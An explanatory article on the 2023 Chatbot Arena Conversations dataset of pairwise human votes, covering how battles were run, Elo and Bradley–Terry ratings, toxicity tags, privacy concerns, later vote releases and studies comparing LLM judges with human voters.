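# Chatbot Arena Conversations: the 2023 dataset of pairwise human votes on chatbot answers

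## April to June 2023: how the votes were collected and what a record holds

Chatbot Arena Conversations is a public dataset of about 33,000 conversations in which people put the same questions to two chatbots and voted for the one that answered better. The chatbots ran on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Voters found out which two models they had been talking to only after voting. LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, gathered the conversations from April to June 2023 on Chatbot Arena, its free website for ranking chatbots, and released them on 20 July. Researchers have since used the votes to rank models, to test whether an LLM can replace a human judge, and to train new chatbots.

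Developers use such votes, known as human preference data, to train chatbots to give answers people like. The votes are expensive to gather, and few good collections were open to outsiders in 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, and noted that this data was not available.

### A battle, step by step

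LMSYS calls each comparison a battle. It starts when a visitor types a question into an empty box. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they deliberately offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted visitors' own varied questions.

The site sends the question to two models, which the visitor can't choose, and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to its launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS at first favoured pairs that it expected to make strong match-ups. It then switched to drawing models uniformly. As a result, some pairs appeared far more often than others.

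After reading both answers, the visitor can vote or write another message, which again goes to both models. Chiang and colleagues meant the second option to let undecided visitors keep chatting until they could pick a winner. To end the battle, the visitor picks a winner, calls a tie or clicks a fourth button, "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The visitor can then keep talking to the same two models, but LMSYS analyzed only the votes cast while the names were hidden.

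Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) singles out as a strength. An answer may still reveal the model by naming it or its maker. Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to drop such conversations from the votes they analysed in 2024.

They also had a practical reason for asking voters to pick the better answer rather than score each one out of ten. Thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, but each can compare two answers.

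The voters were volunteers. LMSYS neither paid them nor asked them to register, according to the paper that introduced the data, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They had to accept terms of use that gave LMSYS their consent and the right to release the conversations. In return, they got free access to the models and a public leaderboard, which LMSYS updated regularly to keep people interested.

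### What a record holds

Each battle in the dataset has one record. The table shows an invented example with the fields LMSYS lists in its release post, plus the question ID that researchers use to tell records apart.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Question ID | 7f3a-0192 |
| Model A | vicuna-13b |
| Model B | koala-13b |
| Conversation A | The visitor asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. The answer: let the wax harden, scrape it off, then iron the cloth through paper. |
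| Conversation B | The same question. The answer: wash the cloth in hot water with plenty of soap. |
| Vote | Model A |
| User ID (anonymised) | 4821 |
| Language (detected by software) | English |
| OpenAI moderation tag | Not flagged |
| Additional toxicity tag | Not toxic |
| Timestamp | 14 May 2023, 16:20 |

The vote field can take four values, one for each button, so the dataset distinguishes "both are bad" from an ordinary tie, although many calculations merge the two. The record doesn't include the voter's reasons or how close the contest was. User 4821 may have known that hot water spreads wax, or may have liked the tidier layout. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that each vote combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference.

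### Size and make-up

The dataset holds 33,000 conversations with 20 models, from 13,383 users and in 96 languages. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report these counts in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, their paper on a later, larger dataset from the same website. For comparison, they list a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic that is ten times as large but covers one model, one language and 143 users.

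Nobody registered, so a "user" very probably means an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Zheng and colleagues use "users" and "unique IP addresses" for the same count of about 210,000 in their larger dataset. If "user" does mean an IP address here, someone who voted at home and at work would count as two users, and a whole office might count as one. On average, each user in the Arena data supplied about two and a half votes.

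The average conversation had 1.2 turns, a turn being one message from the visitor and the reply to it. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at least roughly four in five must have ended after the first. The average prompt was 52 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the average answer was 190.

LMSYS's release post also gives larger figures of about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses for 22 models, covering the period from the launch to late July. The dataset stops in June and contains what LMSYS calls "cleaned" conversations, after an attempt to remove any with personal information. The dates don't explain the whole gap, because the ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) used 42,000 anonymous votes collected by 19 June, about 9,000 more than the dataset contains. LMSYS did not break down the difference.

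The line-up of models changed while votes were being collected. In the first week, visitors cast 4,700 valid votes on nine openly available models. LMSYS reported in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude joined in the second week, along with one more open model, and that the total reached 13,000 votes by 8 May. The first week's battles therefore include none of the strongest models of the time.

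The team read two months of prompts and sorted them into eight broad kinds: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Most of the prompts in the first week were in English.

### One voter, and two conversations that drift apart

Because visitors write their own questions, a battle normally has only one voter. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) keeps a single comparison for each question ID and still has 32,980 of them, nearly the whole dataset. In MT-bench, by contrast, a set of 80 two-turn questions that LMSYS published alongside the Arena votes, several people judge answers to the same questions. The same paper draws 2,396 comparisons from only 160 of its question-and-turn combinations. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which covers more than 128,000 later battles from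 the Arena website, prompts also almost never recur from one pair of models to another.

When a vote looks wrong, a reader can't tell from the record whether the visitor clicked carelessly, had an unusual taste, or knew something about the subject that the reader doesn't. It is also impossible to calculate from the dataset alone how often two visitors would agree about the same pair of answers. Zheng and colleagues report that figure for the human judges on MT-bench but not for the Arena. Getting a second opinion on a vote requires showing the two answers to a new judge.

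Individual voters' whims matter little for ranking models, because each model appears in about 3,300 battles on average, enough for the whims to cancel out. A taste that most voters share will not cancel out. Whims matter more to anyone who wants to treat a single record as a reliable example of a better and a worse answer.

The other complication arises only after the first turn, when both models receive the same second message but each has its own first answer as context. Zheng and colleagues give an example from MT-bench. The models are first asked for five artworks to turn into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". One model had listed Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* second and the other had listed the *Mona Lisa*, so they wrote plans for different artworks.

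On the Arena the drift can be worse, because visitors write the follow-up after reading both answers. A complaint that the third step does not work may fit one answer and make no sense after the other. One vote covers the whole conversation, so a visitor who liked A's first answer and B's second has to choose a single button, and the record does not show which turn decided the vote. The longer conversations are probably not typical battles either, since people may have kept chatting because the first answers were hard to choose between. Zheng and colleagues sampled only single-turn Arena votes for their own experiments with LLM judges.

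### From votes to Elo ratings

LMSYS turned the votes into a league table with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every model starts with 1000 points. Before a battle, the two current ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, give model A an expected score, which can be read as its chance of winning:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5. The constant 400 sets the scale: as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it makes a lead of 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. After the vote, A's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the result and the expectation:

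$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and $K$ sets the size of each rating update. Chess commonly uses a $K$ of 32. LMSYS chose 4 so that a few recent battles could not change the rankings much, according to *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial that reprints the group's code.

In June 2023, GPT-4 was rated 1227 and Vicuna-13B, a model that LMSYS had trained, was rated 1061. The gap is 166 points, and $10^{-166/400}$ is about 0.385, so GPT-4's expected score is $1/1.385$, or 0.722. If a visitor prefers Vicuna's answer, GPT-4's rating changes by $4 \times (0 - 0.722) = -2.89$ and drops to 1224.11, while Vicuna gains the same amount and rises to 1063.89. If GPT-4 had won, the more likely result given their ratings, it would have gained only 1.11 points. A tie would have lowered its rating by 0.89 and raised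 Vicuna's by the same amount. LMSYS's code treats "both are bad" as a tie, so Vicuna would have gained those 0.89 points even though the visitor had called its answer bad.

When one model gains points, the other loses the same number, so the average rating stays at 1000 and a rating is meaningful only within its pool. A model's rating can therefore fall when the pool changes, even if the model hasn't become worse. Vicuna-13B led the first table with 1169 points, against eight other open models. Seven weeks later, with GPT-4 and Claude among its opponents, it had 1061.

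The order of the battles matters too, because each update starts from the ratings produced by the previous one. In the 2024 tutorial, LMSYS ran a later set of battles through the formula in reverse order, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place. The group had noticed this instability from the start and had dealt with it by recalculating the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, for reasons given in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). This method uses the same formula for the chance of winning but fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, so the order has no effect. It assumes that a language model's strength never changes. That assumption is safe for a language model whose files LMSYS held but, as LMSYS conceded, less safe for one that a company runs on its own servers and can change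 without notice. The dataset allows either calculation, since every record includes the two names, the vote and the time.

### Who the voters were

With either method, the ratings reflect the preferences of the people who came to the site. Zheng and colleagues write that most users were LLM hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and that people in other lines of work might use a chatbot quite differently. They were describing their larger dataset, but it came from the same website and an overlapping period. Chiang and colleagues repeated the point in 2024 and added that questions typed into a public chat page may not resemble those people ask LLMs in specialised fields or commercial products.

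Neither paper supports this description with a survey, and because voters did not register, LMSYS had no data on their ages, occupations or countries. The skew is plausible for a site that asked people to compare unnamed chatbots without pay in the spring of 2023. Its size is unknown, and researchers cannot correct for it by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, because the records lack the necessary information about voters.

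## July to September 2023: cleaning, release, privacy and the separate LMSYS-Chat-1M

LMSYS wrote that before publishing the dataset it had "attempted" to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name, an address or a telephone number. It didn't explain in its release post how it searched for PII or how many conversations it removed. It removed whole conversations rather than redacting single words, so the remaining conversations keep their full text, including any PII it missed.

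### Offensive conversations and their tags

LMSYS left many offensive conversations in the dataset so that researchers could study how people really use chatbots, including unsafe uses, and how well OpenAI's moderation tool dealt with them. The tool flags content such as hateful, sexual or violent text. Each record has the tool's output and a toxicity tag from LMSYS's own classifiers, which it built by training two existing language models, T5 and RoBERTa, on hand-labelled messages.

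The additional tag is useful because OpenAI's tool misses many toxic prompts. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 English prompts that people had typed into LMSYS's online demo of its Vicuna model in April 2023. An automatic filter set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest, with two reading each prompt. About 7% of all the prompts were toxic. On the half kept for testing, OpenAI's tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts, although 84.3% of its flags were correct. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the other half caught 68.7%, and 75.9% of its flags were correct.

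Most earlier classifiers were trained on social media posts, where people tend to state their views directly. A chatbot user may instead ask politely, without offensive words, for a ranking of races by IQ, or set up a role-play to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

ToxicChat probably grew out of the hand-labelled data behind the Arena tags. Its first author, Zi Lin, also worked on the paper that introduced the Arena votes, and both projects trained RoBERTa on hand-labelled messages. Neither release post confirms the link, so ToxicChat's scores don't measure the accuracy of the Arena tags. They do suggest that when OpenAI's tool doesn't flag a conversation, that is weak evidence that the conversation is harmless. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar view in their paper on LMSYS-Chat-1M, after reading harmful conversations that the tool had not flagged.

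### Licences and terms

LMSYS warned against training chatbots on the data without "appropriate filtering measures", but did not specify any. If OpenAI's moderation tool did as badly on this data as on ToxicChat, removing only the records it flagged would leave most of the toxic ones in.

LMSYS released visitors' prompts under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. It released the models' answers under a CC-BY-NC-4.0 licence, which allows only non-commercial use. Most uses of the dataset need the answers as well as the votes, so the non-commercial restriction applies to them. LMSYS also told users to follow the terms of use of each model whose answers they use.

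### The privacy criticism

Visitors consented by accepting the website's terms of use. According to Lin and colleagues, the Vicuna demo kept its users anonymous and highlighted that their prompts might be reused. However, many people accept terms without reading them, and visitors could not consent for others, such as a colleague whose email they pasted in when asking for a polite reply.

The user ID creates another risk because it stays the same across conversations. Suppose user 4821, from the invented record in the previous section, asks one evening for help with an application to a small village school, and the next morning about the side effects of a drug. Neither message contains a name, but an acquaintance might recognise the writer from the two messages together with their dates and times.

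In LMSYS's defence, the records don't include IP addresses, and most users left little to link, with an average of roughly three messages per user. If each ID stands for an IP address, some people's messages are also spread over several IDs. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), a re-identification study of other chat logs, notes that such splitting can only make people harder to re-identify, but that a rare language can easily reveal who wrote a message. Some of the 96 languages in the Arena dataset probably have very few writers.

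Text can reveal a good deal about its writer even without names. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people stated details such as their age or gender, then had a language model guess those details from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It also made systematic mistakes, such as classifying half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men.

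Those histories were far longer than a typical Arena voter's. Zaman and Garimella excluded anyone with ten messages or fewer, which would rule out the average Arena user. They found most of the clues to gender and country in the first 5% of a history, but for their average volunteer that was more than 50 messages, so their result mainly concerns the heaviest Arena users.

### What audits of other chat logs found

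Nobody appears to have published an audit of the PII left in Chatbot Arena Conversations or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The nearest evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between OpenAI's models and users who got free access in return for sharing their chats. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a commercial PII detector over samples of WildChat's English conversations. They also checked a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had chosen to share.

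The detector found PII in more than 70% of the WildChat queries, even though WildChat's curators had already run a removal tool on the data. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and a name in a story may belong to a fictional character. The detector also mislabelled some computer code as web addresses. Rarer categories, such as email addresses and physical addresses, were more worrying. When the researchers checked these by hand, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people.

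Almost 15% of the queries also touched on a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that PII tools miss because they look for details like names and telephone numbers.

None of these percentages applies to the Arena data, because LMSYS did its own cleaning and WildChat may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests, as Mireshghallah and colleagues caution. They explain that WildChat's removal tool followed fixed rules and often missed PII that was not neatly formatted. LMSYS may have had the same problem, which would fit its cautious wording.

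The release clearly helped researchers, who can't study real prompts and votes without access to them. The user IDs also let them check whether a few people cast a large share of the votes or voted carelessly. There was less reason to publish exact times. Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles, but a sequence number would have preserved that. The privacy risk looks small for a typical voter. It is greater for heavy users and for people whose details someone else typed in.

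### LMSYS-Chat-1M, a different dataset

LMSYS published its next big dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, in September 2023. Its listed fields include neither a user ID nor a timestamp. The two datasets come from the same website and have similar names, but only Chatbot Arena Conversations, released in July, contains votes.

| | Chatbot Arena Conversations | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2023 | September 2023 |
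| Collected | April to June 2023 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 33,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Models | 20 | 25 |
| Users | 13,383 | 210,479 |
| Source | Battles | Battles, chats with one model, and comparisons of two models the user chose |
| Votes | One on every record | None |
| User ID and timestamp | Yes | Not listed |

The difference in size is a little smaller than it looks, because each Arena record contains two conversations, one with each model. Nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, because it was the website's default. Zheng and colleagues left in duplicates and poor-quality chats to show how people used the site. Some clusters of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts.

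The collection periods overlap from April to June, and both datasets include battles, so some conversations may appear in both. Anyone who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on the other should look for duplicates first.

LMSYS had votes for some of the conversations in the larger dataset, but Zheng and colleagues did not publish them because they wanted to examine their quality first. They referred readers who needed votes to the July dataset. They used the unpublished votes to pick 39,000 conversations for a training experiment and to check a method for finding prompts that distinguish models well. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 52% of the 50 prompts that the method rated highly, but on only 22% of 50 that it rated poorly.

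LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no votes, though those experiments could easily suggest that it does. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, describe it as a set of paired answers with a preference label for each pair. They sorted the prompts into 29 topics and compared how often each model won in each one. But the models with the most wins in their data include GPT-4-1106-preview and Claude 2.1, which came out in November 2023, after LMSYS had finished collecting both datasets. They must have used a later set of votes, most likely the one LMSYS released in May 2024. Their findings, such as that the shorter answer won 57.9% of the time, therefore don't describe either of the 2023 datasets.

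### Later releases of votes

In September 2023 Zheng and colleagues were considering releasing new conversations every quarter, if they could find the money and deal with the privacy problems. Later releases of votes were less regular.

On 2 May 2024, LMSYS (2024) and the competition website Kaggle offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which of two answers a user would prefer. Contestants received more than 55,000 conversations with votes as training data. LMSYS had removed personally identifiable information from these conversations. The organisers tested the entries on hidden data.

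Two larger sets followed, with about 100,000 and 140,000 votes. The 100,000-vote set mainly offered more data. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* and had 155,577 votes left after dropping ties and conversations with more than one turn.

The 140,000 votes date from 17 April to 25 July 2025, when the website was called LMArena. By then visitors could continue a conversation with two new models after voting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round, so they start from the same history. After a tie, each new model receives the answer from its own side. About 30% of the votes came from these later rounds, and one session reached 118 votes.

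The records include the full conversations, tags for subjects such as mathematics and creative writing, and a session ID that links a visitor's questions and votes within one continuing conversation. LMArena lists no user ID among the main fields, and the session ID doesn't connect separate visits as the 2023 user ID can.

A smaller set, expert-5k, contains votes on difficult questions from specialised fields. Driss and colleagues report that about 5.5% of the website's votes are of this kind. "Expert" describes the questions, and the voters are ordinary visitors. But the expert votes on MT-bench came mostly from graduate students who knew the subject.

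By mid-November 2026, Arena, the company that now runs the website, had not announced a new set of votes in that year's research posts. On 2 April it released the Arena Leaderboard Dataset, which contains the complete history of its published rankings. Researchers can use it to follow a model's score over time, but they can't recalculate it because the dataset doesn't include the votes. The public sets described here contain about 330,000 votes in total, while Arena said in February 2026 that it had more than five million.

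Arena tells its users that it shares some anonymised votes and their prompts but withholds full conversation logs, partly for privacy. It was less strict in 2025, when it published the full conversations with the 140,000 votes.

Newer votes are also available from outside Arena. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government service that collects votes in much the same way, with the models' names hidden. By February 2026 the service had gathered 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Its developers released the conversations and votes under open licences, after automated filtering to protect privacy.

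## From June 2023: how far the votes agree with LLM judges and with experts

LMSYS collected the votes partly to find out whether a language model could replace the voters. An LLM judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. It is much cheaper than a panel of people and can explain its choices, but it is a good substitute only if it picks the answers people would pick.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared human votes with the choices of three LLM judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. They used a random sample of about 3,000 single-turn votes from the 30,000 they had by then. The sampled votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered answers from nine models, from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as LLaMA-13B. The researchers prompted each judge to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, to ignore the length and order of the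 answers, and to give a short explanation before choosing A, B or a tie.

### Position bias

The order of the answers affected the judges' verdicts. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-bench twice, then showed the judges the resulting 80 pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude for only 23.8%. Claude chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of the pairs. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so it had apparently also been favouring the name "Assistant A".

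This was a hard test, because even a person might struggle to choose between such similar answers. Position bias mostly affects comparisons between answers of similar quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent for 98.8% of the pairs.

For the main experiment, the researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times. They counted any other result as a tie. A judge's "tie" can thus mean that it rated the answers equally good or that its verdict changed with the order.

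### Why 64% and 87% are both correct

GPT-4's verdict matched the voter's in 64% of 3,066 comparisons, GPT-3.5's in 54% and Claude's in 53%. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would score 33%. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, agreement rose to 87% for GPT-4, 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for Claude, and guessing would score 50%. The paper's headline claim of "over 80% agreement" refers to the results without ties.

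Leaving out ties means dropping every comparison in which either the voter or the judge called one. For GPT-4, that leaves 1,944 of the 3,066. The two named the same winner in 87% of those, or about 1,691 comparisons, which is 55% of the total:

$$\frac{0.87 \times 1944}{3066} \approx 0.55$$

In the other 253 or so, they named opposite winners. The 64% figure covers about 1,962 comparisons, so it must include some 271 in which both called a tie. In the remaining 851, one side named a winner and the other called a tie. The same arithmetic for all three judges gives these approximate shares:

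| Judge | Same winner | Both called a tie | Only one called a tie | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 12% | 37% | 9% |
| Claude | 40% | 13% | 39% | 8% |

GPT-4 agreed with the voter in 64% of all battles in the sample, and in 87% of those where both picked a side. The 87% can't be used to estimate how many votes GPT-4 could have replaced, because it leaves out more than a third of them.

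The table also shows that GPT-4 was the best judge because it named a winner much more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude, while all three contradicted the voter about equally often. Voters called ties almost equally often for each judge, so the extra ties for GPT-3.5 and Claude came from the judges, probably in large part because of position bias.

The score without ties also depends on which models are competing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. Any competent judge will therefore score well on a sample with many uneven battles.

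### Does GPT-4 agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Zheng and colleagues concluded that it does, but their evidence comes from MT-bench. They recruited 58 experts, paid them $20 to judge 20 questions, and compared the experts' votes with each other and with GPT-4's verdicts.

| MT-bench comparison | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
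|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |

The claim holds on MT-bench, where GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other. The Arena results have no figure for agreement between humans, because each battle has only one voter. Comparing GPT-4's 87% agreement with voters on the Arena to the experts' 81% agreement with each other on MT-bench is therefore misleading. Unlike the Arena's visitors, the experts judged answers to prepared questions, received instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt, and were asked to use the tie button sparingly.

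The researchers point out that their way of calculating agreement also makes the experts look worse. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would thus score higher than the typical person.

Zheng and colleagues calculated how well such a judge would do. On the first turn, the majority verdict matched an individual expert's 90% of the time with ties excluded and 81% with ties included. GPT-4's rates were lower, at 85% and 66%, so it was about as good as a second expert but not as good as a panel.

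When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or they may not have felt strongly about their original votes.

These scores are out of date because they describe models from the spring of 2023. Later researchers still use the method, asking LLM judges for pairwise verdicts and checking them against Arena votes.

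### A judge trained on the votes

GPT-4 was expensive to use for large numbers of verdicts, so Zheng and colleagues tried to build a cheaper judge from their own Vicuna-13B. Without extra training, Vicuna-13B gave consistent verdicts for at most 16.2% of the pairs in the position-bias test, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies were in the wrong format, depending on the prompt.

They then trained it on 20,000 single-turn Arena votes and used another 2,000 to choose the training settings. The new judge picked one of three labels (A, B or tie) instead of writing out a verdict. Its consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's. On the 3,000 votes from the main experiment, it agreed with the voter 56.8% of the time overall and 85.5% of the time when both named a winner. It fell well short of GPT-4 on the first measure but came close on the second.

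This is also evidence that most of the votes were not random clicks, because a model trained on mostly random votes could not have predicted other people's votes so much better than chance. However, the model may have learned the voters' shared habits, such as a preference for a certain style, as well as what makes an answer good.

### What experts made of the votes

LMSYS checked the quality of its votes more directly in 2024. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 also judged the battles.

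| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Voter and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Chiang and colleagues put the gap between voters and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed most of it to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mainly because some questions have no right answer.

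The gap averages about 14 points in battles against Llama-2-13B but only one point in battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. With so few battles, each percentage could easily be six points too high or too low.

The voters also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did, though both groups preferred it to each of the other two models. It won 81.2% of the voters' votes against Llama-2-13B and 76.3% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the experts' figures ranged from 82.5% to 89.4%. Careless voting would shrink the lead, because random clicks pull every win rate towards 50%, and so would missing the weaker model's factual errors.

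This is a reasonable defence of the votes, but an indirect one for the 2023 dataset, which predates GPT-4-Turbo's release in November 2023 and so contains none of these battles. GPT-4-Turbo was also clearly the stronger model in both match-ups, which makes agreement easier.

Chiang and colleagues also tried to identify bad voters from their voting records. Their method compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags users whose choices are too unusual. They tested it on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the bad users and one normal user. The normal users had each cast at least 50 votes, far more than the average user in the 2023 dataset, so such a method would be of little use there.

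### Careless votes and differences of taste

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined how much bad votes could distort a ranking. They used the 2024 release of 55,000 votes on 64 models and assumed that the existing votes were correct. They then replaced some of them with random votes, as if some visitors had clicked without reading, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

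When 10% of the votes were random, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. When 1% were random, no model moved more than two places. Deliberate cheating had a larger effect. When 10% of the votes were rigged in favor of Llama-2-13B, it rose to 28th.

Random votes don't favour any model, so the moves in opposite directions were probably due to chance among models with similar scores. Such moves are more likely when each model has few battles. They should be less likely in the 2023 dataset, which has about 3,300 battles per model on average, against about 1,700 in the 2024 release. Zhao and colleagues tested what would happen if 10% of voters were careless, but they had no way to estimate the true share, which could be much lower or higher.

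The researchers treat votes that reflect honest differences of taste separately. They call these votes "arbitrary" but argue that they are not noise, because they show that people find two models about equally good. To see how much careful people disagree, the researchers asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated specific aspects, such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

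A case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows how this can happen. Seven people compared two answers. All seven found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, and six found A more persuasive. Yet three preferred A overall and four preferred B. They apparently disagreed about which qualities mattered more, although some may have marked A down because its text was cut off. Of 21 LLM judges, 15 preferred A.

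The 2023 dataset would have recorded only one of those seven votes. Cleaning it by deleting votes that GPT-4 disagrees with will therefore remove some honest minority opinions along with the mistakes.

LLM judges' verdicts also tend not to show such splits. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested a judge on comparisons from other datasets, using a prompt from the Arena team. The judge named a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. GPT-4's tendency to name a winner helped its scores in 2023, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know when people disagree.

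### How newer judges differ from voters

Some of the disagreement between judges and voters follows a pattern. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for such patterns in 5,000 single-turn battles from the later release of 100,000 votes. They used six judges, including GPT-4.1 and several small open models. They assumed that a judge's preference between two answers, $Z_{\text{judge}}$, depends on the human preference, $Z_{\text{human}}$, and on other differences between the answers:

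$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

Here $X$ is a list of measured differences, such as length or the amount of bold text, and $\beta$ scales the human preference. The numbers in $\gamma$ measure how far each difference shifts the judge's preference away from the voters' preference. If $\gamma$ is zero for length, for example, length affects the judge's preference exactly as much as it affects people's.

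All six judges gave less credit than the voters did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The gaps were smallest for GPT-4.1, the strongest judge.

The result for length is surprising, because LLM judges have a reputation for favoring long answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. The two findings are compatible, since a judge can favor long answers less strongly than the voters do. Correcting a judge for this preference could then make it agree less with people.

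Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences on technical questions, though they had fewer of those. Their study can't show that length or bold text caused anyone's choice, because they didn't change either one in the answers.

Earlier studies, such as Li, Zhou and colleagues' *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), tested qualities the researchers had chosen in advance. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, instead used software to search for recurring differences between answers. They combined the 100,000-vote release with two other preference datasets and removed questions with a factually correct answer, which left 27,734 comparisons.

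GPT-5.1 agreed with people in 70.0% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 68.0% and Gemini 3 Flash in 70.5%. The three models agreed with each other about 82% of the time, so asking several of them would not replace asking several people. They were more likely than people to choose concrete, measurable advice over answers that accepted uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also more likely to choose refusals of harmful requests. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

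Position bias also persisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, although the order was random, whereas in 2023 Claude had favoured the first.

GPT-4's score of 87% left out ties and every case in which its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Wedgwood and colleagues had the models choose a winner every time, and used only questions on which opinions can reasonably differ, so their results do not mean that judges have become worse.

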